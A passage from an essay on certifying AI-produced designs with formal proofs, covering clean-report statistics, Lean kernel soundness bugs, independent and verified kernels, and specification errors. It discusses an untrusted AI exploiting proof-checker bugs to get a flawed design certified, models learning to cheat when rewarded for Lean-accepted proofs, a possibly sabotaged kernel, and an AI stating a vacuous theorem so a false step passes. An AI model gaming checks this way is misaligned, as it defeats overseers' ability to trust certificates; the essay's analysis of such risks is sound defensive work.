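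How little reassurance a clean report provides depends on the analyst's coverage. Let p be the probability, before the search, that the design has a flaw, and let c be the probability that the analyst would find at least one flaw in a flawed design. If reviewers weed out all the false alarms, then

P(flawed, given a clean report) = p(1 − c)/(1 − pc).

| Chance c of exposing a flawed design | Chance of a flaw after a clean report, if it was 50% before | Chance of a flaw after a clean report, if it was 90% before |
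|---|---|---|
| 20% | 44% | 88% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 85% | 13% | 57% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

If a large program almost certainly has flaws, people should still think it probably has one after seeing a clean report from an analyst with c at 85%. The same report justifies more confidence in a small controller that engineers already have good reason to trust. In either case, a certifier who does not know c cannot say how much confidence the report justifies.

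In some cases, a later search has found an important flaw after an earlier one found none. In *AI meets Cryptography 2*, Chaliasos and Pham (2026) scanned OpenVM, a system similar in purpose to Miden, with two leading models, and again when newer versions came out. The models reported several flaws, some rated critical, but none was exploitable. Chaliasos and Pham then ran their own company's auditing tool for more than nine and a half hours, and it found a critical flaw in a library. The flaw would have let a dishonest prover pass off false mathematical statements as true in any program that relied on the library's check.

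The earlier scans missed a serious flaw, and Chaliasos and Pham think this was because the models examined parts of the system separately. Two parts that are secure on their own can be insecure together, for instance if each relies on the other to check an input. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, since the new tool differed from the earlier scans in several ways. Chaliasos and Pham also have a commercial interest in the result.

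The instructions can make a large difference too. A flaw in Category Labs' code had crashed one computer on a test network. Opus 4.8 repeatedly reviewed the code and the design document without finding the flaw. When it was given a formal specification of what the code should do and asked to sketch a proof, it produced a bogus one. The engineers then asked it to look for a counterexample to the specification, and it found the flaw. An analyst should therefore be told to try to break a design, and a certifier should find out what instructions the analyst was given.

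Human searches also miss flaws. Axiom describes a flaw in Orchard, a payment protocol used by the cryptocurrency Zcash, that went undetected through four years of testing and audits before a researcher found it with one of Anthropic's models. AI has also helped to find flaws in tools that certifiers use. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) reports one such bug in Lean, though it was outside Lean's kernel.

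### Estimating the flaws that remain

Two searches of the same design can give an estimate of how many flaws both have missed. Category Labs explains the method with the example of counting frogs. A biologist catches some frogs in a pond, marks them and lets them go, then catches a second group and counts how many have marks. If half of the second group are marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the frogs.

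For flaws, suppose one search finds 40, another finds 30, and 20 appear in both lists. The second search found 20 of the first search's 40 flaws, or half. If the searches are independent, it should also have found about half of all the flaws, so its 30 flaws imply a total of about 60. In general,

estimated total = (found by the first × found by the second) / found by both,

which here is 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The two lists contain 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 different flaws, so about 10 remain. Chance alone could easily move the estimate by five or so in either direction.

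The larger uncertainty is whether the two searches are independent. Suppose the design has 60 flaws that the searches can find and another 40 that are too subtle for either. The searches could still find 40 and 30 flaws, with 20 in common. The estimate would still be 60 although the true total is 100, and nothing in the two lists would reveal the 40 subtle flaws.

Less extreme similarity between the searches also makes the estimate too low. The next table assumes a design with 100 flaws, of which the first search finds two-thirds and the second finds half. As before, r is the correlation between the searches' misses.

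| Correlation r | Flaws found by at least one search | Flaws actually missed | Flaws the method estimates were missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | 17 | 17 |
| 0.16 | 80 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 74 | 26 | 4 |
| 0.60 | 69 | 31 | 1 |

As the searches become more alike, together they miss more flaws, but the estimate of how many they missed falls. At r = 0.39, the estimate would be four remaining flaws when there were 26. The correlations are the average and the extremes from Kohli's test of language models, and may differ for pairs of analysts.

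This makes a recent observation hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. From January 2027, the company will therefore normally give maintainers 30 days instead of 90 before it makes a serious flaw public. More overlap could mean that each model now finds a larger share of all the flaws, in which case few remain. It could also mean that the models find the same easy flaws and miss the same hard ones. Both are probably happening to some extent, and the amount of overlap can't show which matters more.

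The method is more useful when the searches work differently, such as a language model and a program that feeds in random inputs, or an AI and a human team. The estimate can then be too high rather than too low, which is the safer mistake for a certifier. For example, if one search is good at finding memory errors and the other at finding faulty permissions, they may find few of the same flaws, which makes the estimate too high.

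### Trials that would settle the question

The best way to measure how much a clean report shows is to give analysts designs with flaws known only to the testers. The competition chips are a natural starting point because researchers already use them as benchmarks. But once a list of planted flaws is public, a model may have learned it in training. Category Labs could not rule this out for some of its own trials, so its most informative cases are two flaws that it had never discussed with Anthropic's models, both of which Opus 4.8 missed. Category Labs warns that it ran too few trials to support firm conclusions.

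A convincing trial would need hundreds of flaws. By the rule for failure-free tests, an analyst would have to find about 300 independent flaws without missing any before testers could claim, with 95% confidence, that its coverage was above 99%. If each design contained one flaw, testers could use 99% as c in the formula for clean reports. They would also have to publish separate results for different kinds of flaw, especially those that arise only when several parts interact, because an analyst could have an excellent average and still miss every flaw of one kind.

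Testers could use formal proof to do this with flaws that nobody planted. After an analyst has searched a program, they would try to prove it correct. The analyst should have reported any flaw that blocks the proof. In Category Labs' second case, a proof about the code exposed an error that ordinary review by Claude had missed. Material for larger trials now exists. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes proofs for 123 software libraries, and the project also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such a trial would count only flaws that violate the property being proved.

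Developers could also keep their clean reports and compare them with flaws found later. If they published a dated hash of each report, as Anthropic does for the flaws it finds, nobody could later drop the reports that proved wrong. After a few years, anyone could count how many of the designs had turned out to have serious flaws that the reports missed. The models would be obsolete by then, but this would test analysts on the flaws that real designs contain.

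Any such figure would apply only to designs similar to those tested. High coverage of memory errors in C programs would be of little use to the owner of a chemical plant, who would need separate trials of hazard analysis, including AI-assisted STPA.

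## Whether the certifier itself can be trusted

If an analyst misses a flaw, a sound certifier will still reject any supposed proof that the design is safe. But if the certifier accepts a false proof, people may not find out until the design fails in use. The argument for a small proof checker depends on it being extremely unlikely to accept a false proof. Lean is a good test case because many AI projects rely on it and people found several serious bugs in it in the summer of 2026, mostly with AI's help.

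### The false disproof of July

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the conjecture, which he had used AI assistance to produce. The disproof was false, but Lean's kernel accepted it because the kernel left out a check on one kind of definition. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan isolated the cause in a small example that proved a contradiction, and reported it. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's chief architect, Leonardo de Moura (2026), blames a programming mistake, not the logic that the kernel implements.

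The disproof also passed a week-old version of a second checker, nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote independently in Rust. Nanoda made the check that the official kernel left out, but that version had an unrelated bug. The current version no longer had the bug when Gopinathan made his report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen the public report of nanoda's bug.

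Kumar does not seem to have wanted to fool people for long. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post about a bet on Lean's reliability, explains that he used the disproof to publicise his company, which works with a different proof checker. Anyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could discover that it was a cheat.

The bug was still a failure of the trusted base, and an analyst that knew about it could have used it to get any design certified. The repair came within an hour of Gopinathan's report, but this is only partly reassuring, because anyone who had found the bug earlier could have used it in secret.

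Lean's official guidance already allowed for the possibility that AI might attempt something like this. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", meaning that they may be designed to mislead the user or exploit bugs. For such proofs it recommends the tool comparator, which extracts the proof in isolation and compares the proven statement with one the user trusts. But the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that even comparator was vulnerable to the July bug.

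### The search for more bugs

On 22 July, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026). After the Collatz episode, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI also began looking for bugs, using an AI specialised in cybersecurity. It soon found more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them.

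OpenAI's internal models then found three further ways to prove a contradiction. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) places two of them in the kernel and one in the runtime, the supporting software that manages memory while Lean runs. An OpenAI agent turned one of the kernel bugs into two working exploits. The developers also stopped using old versions of an outside library for large-number arithmetic because bugs in those versions could make Lean give wrong results, as the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) warns.

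| Date of fix | Where the flaw was | What would still have caught a false proof |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | Kernel, if hostile code ran in the same process | Checking the proof in a separate process |
| 28 July | Kernel, in a check on one kind of definition | A current version of nanoda |
| 21 August | Kernel, in its record of earlier comparisons | Nanoda |
| 21 August | Kernel, in a test of whether an expression is a claim | Probably lean4lean, a third checker; nanoda accepted the false proof |
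| 21 August | Runtime, in its memory management | Any checker that does not use this runtime |
| 21 August | Outside arithmetic library | Any checker that does not use this library |

One backup checker would not have been enough. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel in July, because its code for that kind of definition is adapted from the kernel's. Nanoda shared one of the August bugs. But running current versions of all three checkers, each in its own process, would probably have caught every false proof in the table.

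OpenAI's three bugs all needed deliberately constructed input, so they hardly matter to a mathematician checking her own work. But a certifier that checks proofs from an untrusted AI has to be robust to that kind of input. Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. He also recalls that people had found very few bugs of this kind in earlier years, though this may only mean that nobody had searched as hard.

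The runtime bug also shows that the trusted base is larger than the kernel. De Moura told Lorica (2026), in *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?*, that people who rely on a result from Lean need to trust only the kernel. But a correct kernel can give a wrong answer if the software under it corrupts its memory. *Who watches the watchers* describes another memory bug in Lean's runtime, found in April during tests of a verified program. In the case Ilunga reported, a fault in a text-handling function made Lean display its usual check marks beside a nonsense proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

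In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) draws a harsher conclusion from the July episode. Lean's kernel has built-in rules for complicated kinds of definition. In HOL Light, an older proof assistant, people derive such definitions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, so a mistake in the derivation can't create a contradiction. The work is extremely tedious, but Paulson thinks anyone whose main concern is soundness should prefer such a system, or Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of its own correctness. Lean's developers seem to accept part of this criticism, since they are trying to simplify their kernel.

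Paulson also doubts the value of independent checkers, which slides from Lean (2026) defend on the grounds that disagreements between kernels expose bugs. On 30 July, Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. The August results weaken Paulson's objection, because nanoda rejected several false proofs that the official kernel had accepted. But people found those bugs by looking for them, not through an unexpected disagreement between checkers.

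### More kernels, and one with a proof

In October, Lean's developers released a command that exports a proof as plain data and rechecks it in a sandbox, an isolated environment where hostile code can do little harm. De Moura (2026) explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that Lean now comes with four kernels besides the official one: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. In the strictest mode, the command runs all of them. It also runs a version of the official kernel designed to stop when its memory becomes corrupted, instead of giving a wrong answer.

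Suppose each of the five kernels has an independent 10% chance of containing a bug that an AI could exploit. The chance that all five have one is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, and the AI would still need a single proof that exploited all five bugs. But if Lean's logic itself allowed a contradiction, every kernel that implemented the logic correctly would accept a proof of it. If the chance of such a flaw were 1%, adding more kernels would not bring the total risk below about 1%.

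Con-leche is meant to remove this shared risk as well as ordinary programming mistakes. It is the first Lean kernel written in Lean with a proof of consistency. De Moura defines consistency to mean that every collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. In such a model, each claim corresponds to a set, and a proof of the claim to a member of that set. A contradiction corresponds to the empty set, which has no members, so con-leche can never accept a proof of a contradiction.

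This guarantee still depends on several things:

- The set theory behind the model must be consistent. Some assumption like this is unavoidable, because by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent system that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.
- The official kernel must have been right to accept the consistency proof.
- The formal statement of consistency must mean what people think it means.
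- Lean's compiler and runtime must turn con-leche's source code into a program that behaves as the code says.
- The operating system and the hardware must work correctly while con-leche runs.

Con-ron deals mainly with the fourth item. Joachim Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used the verification tool Aeneas to prove that the translation follows con-leche's checking algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime is very unlikely to have an exact counterpart in Rust's, so a false proof would probably not pass both programs. Con-ron still depends on con-leche's consistency proof, and it also requires trust in Aeneas and the Rust compiler.

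Using the official kernel to check a proof about a competing kernel is somewhat circular. A bug in the official kernel could have let a false consistency proof through. But the known bugs needed deliberately constructed input, so this would be unlikely to happen by accident. Others can also recheck the consistency proof with nanoda, which does not use Lean's runtime.

### A checker that Claude wrote

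A flaw could also be deliberate, because Claude wrote both con-leche and its consistency proof, under what de Moura calls "heavy supervision" by Breitner. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write code and proofs, but not the proof checker.

Their rule is meant to keep people from having to trust an AI, and con-leche partly achieves this. Claude in effect submitted a design (the new kernel) with a certificate (the consistency proof), and the official kernel, which existed long before con-leche, checked the certificate. If that check was sound and the statement of consistency is right, it doesn't matter who wrote con-leche.

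Con-leche is also safe as an extra check. If people accept a proof only when every kernel accepts it, adding a kernel can only make acceptance harder. Even a sabotaged con-leche could not get a false proof past the others, as long as it could not interfere with them.

The risk is greater if con-leche replaces the other checkers, and people have good reasons to run it alone. It checks the whole of Mathlib, the Lean community's main library of mathematics, with 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel. It can also run on many processor threads, while the official kernel uses only one. Anyone who relies on con-leche alone depends entirely on its consistency proof. Before that becomes normal, people who did not build con-leche should read the statement of consistency, and checkers from other sources should recheck the proof.

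Tegmark and Omohundro's rule is probably too strict for a checker that comes with such a proof. It still makes sense for the first checker in the chain, which no earlier checker can examine.

### Four questions about a proof nobody understands

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. The hypothesis concerns where a certain function equals zero, and mathematicians had tried to prove it since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) pointed out two days later that nobody had yet understood the proof, so confidence in it had to come from the checking.

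The mathematician Kevin Buzzard had just published a guide to checking AI-written Lean code, the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), which lists four questions. The day after Alpöge's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four.

| Question | Evidence for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the claim in words? | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it |
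| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported file |
| Does the code prove that statement? | Two independent tools confirmed that it does |
| Is the proof valid? | Several checkers accepted it, including the official kernel, con-leche and con-ron |

The first question needs human judgement. A formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, but Lean will compile the statement without an error. Buzzard also notes that OpenAI published Lean code with about 290 of its recent mathematics papers, and that in around 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Alpöge could not have adjusted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis to suit the proof, because Mathlib already contained it.

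Answering the second question can require an unusually powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company that he could not say anything about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the code compiled.

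The third question is necessary because Lean lets people redefine its notation, so a line that looks like the right theorem can mean something else. To rule this out, community members wrote the statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib. The two tools then compared this statement with the theorem in Alpöge's code.

On the fourth question, the checkers worked on an exported copy of the proof, which contains data and no program that could attack them. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. An extra axiom could have let the proof assume the result Alpöge wanted to prove.

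Claude worked on the Riemann proof and wrote con-leche, and Andrew Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. AI models can share errors, so the evidence would be weaker if it all came from Claude. But nanoda and the official kernel did not come from Claude, and other people repeated the compilation themselves.

The four questions are also useful for smaller projects. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applied them to 26 Lean files behind claims on its own website. Six kernels accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and 13 statements on the website were stronger than what the files proved. The sample is small, but it suggests that the kernel is often not the weakest point. A valid Lean proof also does not show that an accompanying written proof is correct, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue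 about one of OpenAI's results in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*.

### When proofs become too large to recheck

The exported Riemann proof is about 62 gigabytes. By the evening of 20 November, nanoda and con-leche had both accepted it. The official kernel had rechecked all 175,187 parts of the compiled code but was still checking the exported copy. The communities' statement the next day lists the official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export.

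The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one of its definitions. A newer con-leche accepted the proof in its verified mode. Lean4lean passed every part of the code, but only after Sutherland raised its step limit for five of them. None of these problems was evidence against the proof, but they show why people should distinguish "rejected" from "could not check", and why a checker's consistency proof has to cover its new features. Otherwise, someone could keep extending a checker until it accepted a bad proof.

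De Moura warns that the present method will not work for much larger projects. One Lean proof already has more than 50 million lines, and people have proposed libraries of over a billion lines. The last column of the table is a rough extrapolation that assumes everything grows in proportion to the number of lines.

| | Riemann proof (17 million lines) | Library of 1 billion lines |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the export | 62 gigabytes | 3.6 terabytes |
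| Memory for con-leche | About 50 gigabytes | About 3 terabytes |
| Time for con-leche on 64 threads | 3 minutes | 3 hours |
| Time for nanoda on 80 threads | 28 minutes | 27 hours |

If this is roughly right, memory would be a bigger obstacle than time. Few people have access to a computer with 3 terabytes of memory, so fewer outsiders could repeat the check independently. Lean's developers are working on more compact exports and on ways to recheck only what has changed.

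Paulson regards stored proofs as a waste of memory and compares them to a spare car that people tow everywhere, only for it to break down when they need it. The Riemann proof is a good argument for storing them. Because Alpöge's proof could be exported in full, strangers could check it with programs written by several people, including a kernel with its own consistency proof. If the system had kept only the final theorems, they would have had to rerun the 17 million lines in the original proof assistant and trust its kernel.

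### Where the checking can stop

The official kernel checked the proof about con-leche, which is itself a proof checker, but nobody has proved the official kernel correct. Lean4lean follows the kernel's design closely, and de Moura expected people to finish verifying lean4lean within months. But some checker would have to accept that proof too, so adding another proof will always leave something unproved.

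That is acceptable if each new step leaves people relying on something simpler, better tested or less likely to fail in the same way. A short statement of consistency is easier to read than a whole kernel. Mathematicians have relied on set theory for about a century, and an inconsistency in it would cause much bigger problems than unreliable certificates for controllers. People can't prove that a processor will never make an error, but they can run different checkers on different makes of computer. Another layer of proof is worthwhile only if it removes a risk that is large compared with the others. For the tank, a faulty gauge is far more likely to cause an overflow than a bug in five separate kernels.

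Certifying designs from a very capable AI requires more caution, because the AI may search for the one bug remaining in the certifier. The design's owner can require several current checkers to accept the proof, and can keep an exported copy of it. If a checker later turns out to have a bug, the owner can recheck the saved proof with the repaired version. A person's approval is much harder to recheck, because the reasons for it may exist only in that person's memory.

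Trust in Lean should rise if long searches by the strongest AI models stop finding serious bugs, especially if those models can still find bugs that testers planted. It should also rise if outsiders confirm con-leche's consistency proof and complete the one for lean4lean. The worst news would be a false proof that every current kernel accepted. A false proof that con-leche alone accepted would also be serious, since it would mean one of the five assumptions behind its guarantee had failed.

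Max and Thomas, who wrote the post about Lean's reliability, have bet $256 on whether an AI-generated Lean proof will mislead experts within a year. For Max to win, the proof must pass comparator, at least two experienced Lean programmers must examine it, and its flaw must escape notice for at least 48 hours.

Max expects AI to find and exploit bugs in Lean because AI companies have begun to reward models for proofs that Lean accepts. A model that exploits a bug during training would receive the same reward as one that finds a real proof, and could learn to cheat. Thomas also expects AI to find and exploit more bugs. But he thinks exploits are usually fragile, and that experts can examine an exported proof in so many ways that they would soon notice something odd.

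If Max wins, people will still have to find out whether the checker was at fault. The bet covers bugs in Lean, but it also covers a valid proof of a statement that is subtly different from the intended one, which would not be evidence against the checker.

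## Whether the certificate covers the real danger

A valid proof of the wrong claim can do as much harm as a false proof, and no proof checker will reject it. The claim may leave out the danger that people care about, or it may describe a machine that differs from the one they use. As AI makes proofs easier to produce, these errors probably matter more than bugs in proof checkers, at least for software.

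### From tests to theorems

In October 2026, Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A library is code that other programs reuse. All 123 belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually tests open-source software.

The researchers took their claims from existing *fuzz tests*. A fuzz test is a short program that passes a block of data to a library. A second program, the fuzzer, generates huge numbers of these blocks, many of them malformed, and records any that make the test crash. Fuzzing finds many bugs but cannot show that none remain. A fuzzer running a million inputs a second would test about 3 × 10¹⁵ in a century, while the number of possible inputs under 64 megabytes has more than 150 million digits.

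EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how the tests became theorems. For each compiled test program, the researchers stated formally what ought to happen when it runs:

For every input under 64 megabytes, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion.

An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code and expects always to hold. Claude wrote a proof of each claim, and the kernel of Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, checked it. Because the tests already existed, Claude had less freedom to choose an easy claim than if it had written the specifications from scratch.

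The proofs cover 239 tests, or about two per library, and the work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) puts their total length at 180 million lines, which is about 750,000 per test.

Claude had to patch some long-hidden bugs before it could prove anything about the tests they affected, because a bug that can make a test crash also makes the claim about that test false. In those cases the proof covers only the patched version and doesn't protect people who still run the old one. Claude also failed to prove some claims, so the code they describe may or may not have a bug.

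### One certificate in plain words

Suppose one of the libraries decodes pictures, and its test passes a file to the decoder. The table shows what such a proof would mean for the decoder's users.

| What might go wrong | Does the proof rule it out? |
|---|---|
| A malformed 10-megabyte file makes the test program write outside its memory | Yes, if the model of the chip and of Linux is right |
| A 70-megabyte file does the same | No, because the file is too large |
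| The decoder crashes when two threads use it at once | No, because the model has only one thread |
| A function that the test never calls crashes | No |
| The decoder crashes on an ordinary laptop | No, because the laptop runs different machine code |
| The decoder flips an X-ray, and a surgeon operates on the wrong side | No, because the program exits normally |

The last row is an example of a logic bug, in which software breaks an unwritten rule about how it should work. Logic bugs rarely cause the failures that automatic tests detect, so a proof based on those tests will usually miss them too. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports a trial of four ways to find them with language models, in which the simplest methods worked best. For now, searching for logic bugs is the main defence against them, even in a library with a proof.

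The fourth row depends on the quality of the test. If a faulty test never reaches the risky part of a library, a theorem based on it will be true but nearly useless. FuzzingBrain (2026) audited 586 fuzz tests from 70 OSS-Fuzz projects and proposed 53 repairs, 45 of which had been confirmed or adopted by the time of writing. The repairs also exposed two real bugs in the software.

The fifth row affects most users because the proofs are about machine code for RISC-V, an open processor design, while most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM chips with a different standard C library. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program on x86 with glibc, the usual C library. Such a proof is much harder. For example, the routine that compares two pieces of text has 14 instructions in the RISC-V version and 316 in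 the version that glibc selected for the test machine.

Leip's proof is closer to real use, but it depends on more conditions. The processor must be the same model as the one in the test machine, Linux must never refuse a request for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. The proven claim also allows the program to crash during startup, before its main part begins.

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should name the properties that have been proved instead of calling software "formally verified". This seems right, because "verified picture decoder" suggests that all six rows are safe when the proof covers only one.

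### seL4 and the helicopter

The operating system core seL4 has a much broader proof. In 2009, its developers proved that its C code does exactly what its specification requires, for every input. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that this took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. Claude's proofs took far less time, but the comparison is unfair because they covered only the no-crash claim, and a program can meet that claim and still give wrong answers.

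Later proofs showed that seL4 prevents one program from reading or changing another's memory without permission. DARPA tested this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. The vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot.

At first, professional attackers could easily take over the helicopter. Engineers then rebuilt its software in separate compartments on top of seL4. They gave the attackers six weeks and control of the compartment that ran the camera, but the attackers never reached the flight controls.

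This is stronger evidence than a proof alone, because the attackers were free to look for anything the proof had missed. But it only covers attacks through software. Keeping programs apart does not stop someone from jamming the helicopter's radio, sending it false satellite signals or stealing the operator's password. It also doesn't protect the camera, because the attackers already controlled it.

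The original seL4 proof also assumed that the compiler, the processor, the start-up code and a few hundred lines of handwritten assembly code were correct. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for some processors. In 2018, researchers published Meltdown and Spectre, two ways to read secret data by measuring side effects of how modern processors save time. seL4's proofs used a description of the processor that left out such effects, so secrets could leak even if the proofs were valid.

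### A certificate for Signal

More recent work comes closer to the properties that users care about. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents at Google DeepMind to prove security properties of the code behind Signal, a messaging service. One property, forward secrecy, means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages. Another, post-compromise security, means that a conversation can become private again after an attacker loses access.

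The proofs are about unmodified machine code for ARM chips, which most phones use. An AI agent wrote the specifications under human guidance, and Lean's kernel accepted only proofs of the approved versions. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof, which depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor.

These properties are far more useful than the absence of crashes, but they don't guarantee that nobody else will learn what a user wrote. In March 2025, senior US officials discussed plans for air strikes in a Signal group to which one of them had accidentally added a journalist. Signal's cryptography worked as intended and delivered the messages to him. Spyware on a recipient's phone would also expose messages, because it can read the screen.

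### How the statement goes wrong

Humans reviewed Signal's specifications. When an AI model writes the specification and the world model as well as the proof, and nobody reviews them, the result can be much less reliable.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain why in *The proof is in the spec*. They work at Runtime Verification, which sells verification services, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, but their examples are easy to check. They begin with the head of Anthropic's Claude Code, who asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalise some of the company's software and got 16 proposed fixes from a few short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real and call this an excellent way to find more. But they argue that it does not show the software is now correct, because people still have to confirm that the formal model matches the code and that the theorems are the ones they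 want proved.

A mismatch between a formal model and the code can be hard to notice. Researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that keeps copies of its data on several computers, in the formal language TLA+. Claude returned essentially the textbook description of the method Etcd is based on. This description passed every check but had little to do with Etcd itself. Across leading AI models, such descriptions scored close to 100% for correct syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

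The remedy Tolmach and Klaus prefer is a program that translates code into a formal model by fixed rules. If a rule is wrong, correcting it repairs every translation that uses it. It takes less work to check a model by running it and the original program on the same inputs and comparing the results, but this can miss differences on inputs that nobody tries.

Even with an accurate model, the theorem may be empty. In one of their examples, an AI model had to formalise this false step:

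If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51.

The correct result is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI model added the condition that x is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the statement now covers no cases, and any conclusion follows from its premise. A proof checker will accept the false step as a theorem. A certificate for a machine would have the same defect if its world model contained two incompatible assumptions.

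Errors like this are common. In another cited study, an AI agent produced graduate-level mathematical statements that compiled in Lean 89.5% of the time but were faithful to the original only 60.5% of the time. If both figures count all the statements, about a third of those that compiled had the wrong meaning. Mathematical statements are already precise, so a vague requirement such as "the plant must be safe" may be harder to formalise faithfully.

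A specification can also be accurate but incomplete. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library. The attack found two bugs, and according to jmason.ie (2026), the proofs covered neither. One was the April memory bug in Lean's runtime. The other let an attacker disable the program, and the proofs missed it because no specification forbade it.

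### Translating a proof and translating a claim

*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* raises the related concern that a formal text may not match the argument people wrote. Its main case is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can break down in finite time. OpenAI published a written proof along with a version in Lean.

Bastounis and colleagues distinguish two tasks. In proof translation, somebody has already stated the theorem correctly in Lean, and an AI model has to turn a written proof of it into one that Lean accepts. In faithful translation of a text, the AI model has to preserve the meaning of the whole text, including its definitions, claims and reasoning.

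Their examples concern proof translation. The simplest is the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1.

This is true, since p(x) = (x − 1)²(x + 1). Bastounis and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof based on the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)², which give −1 at x = 0, although p(0) is 1. They asked it for the same argument in Lean, and it returned a valid proof with the correct factors. Anyone who took the Lean code as support for the written proof would have been misled.

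Bastounis and colleagues found less obvious differences in the Navier–Stokes proof. At one point, the written version controls a function's first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function, while the Lean version needs m + 5 and so proves a slightly weaker result. At another, both the bound and the reasoning differ. They do not say the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is true.

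This sort of mismatch is mostly harmless for a certifier. The machine's owner needs the safety claim to be true, but doesn't need the formal proof to follow the argument in the designer's report. The mismatch would matter if engineers used an intermediate result from the report, such as the stronger bound, in another design.

The paper's theoretical result concerns faithful translation, the task relevant to specifications. The result is that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem, but a simple one can reach the answer in the limit: run the program, guess "never stops", and change the guess if it stops. The guess will eventually be right and stay right, although nobody may know when. Bastounis and colleagues argue that no procedure of this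 type can resolve ambiguities in general, even if it combines any fixed number of such limits.

That rules out an algorithm that translates every possible text correctly, but not a correct translation of a particular specification. Similarly, programmers can prove that particular programs halt, even though no algorithm can decide this for every program. People can also settle an ambiguity by asking the author what was meant, which an algorithm with only the text cannot do.

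### Asking the user and testing the specification

Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, starts from this last point. Only the user knows what they want, so nobody else can have the final say on whether a specification is right. Even "remove duplicates" has two meanings. For the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, keeping one copy of each number gives 1, 2, 3, 4, while removing every repeated number gives 1, 3, 4.

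A tool called TiCoder looks for inputs on which several AI-written programs disagree, and asks the user which result is correct. In a study of 15 professional developers, this raised the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly from 40% to 84%. The study was small and used short benchmark problems. People can probably answer such questions well about a list of numbers, but an operator may not know what a chemical plant should do in a situation nobody has seen.

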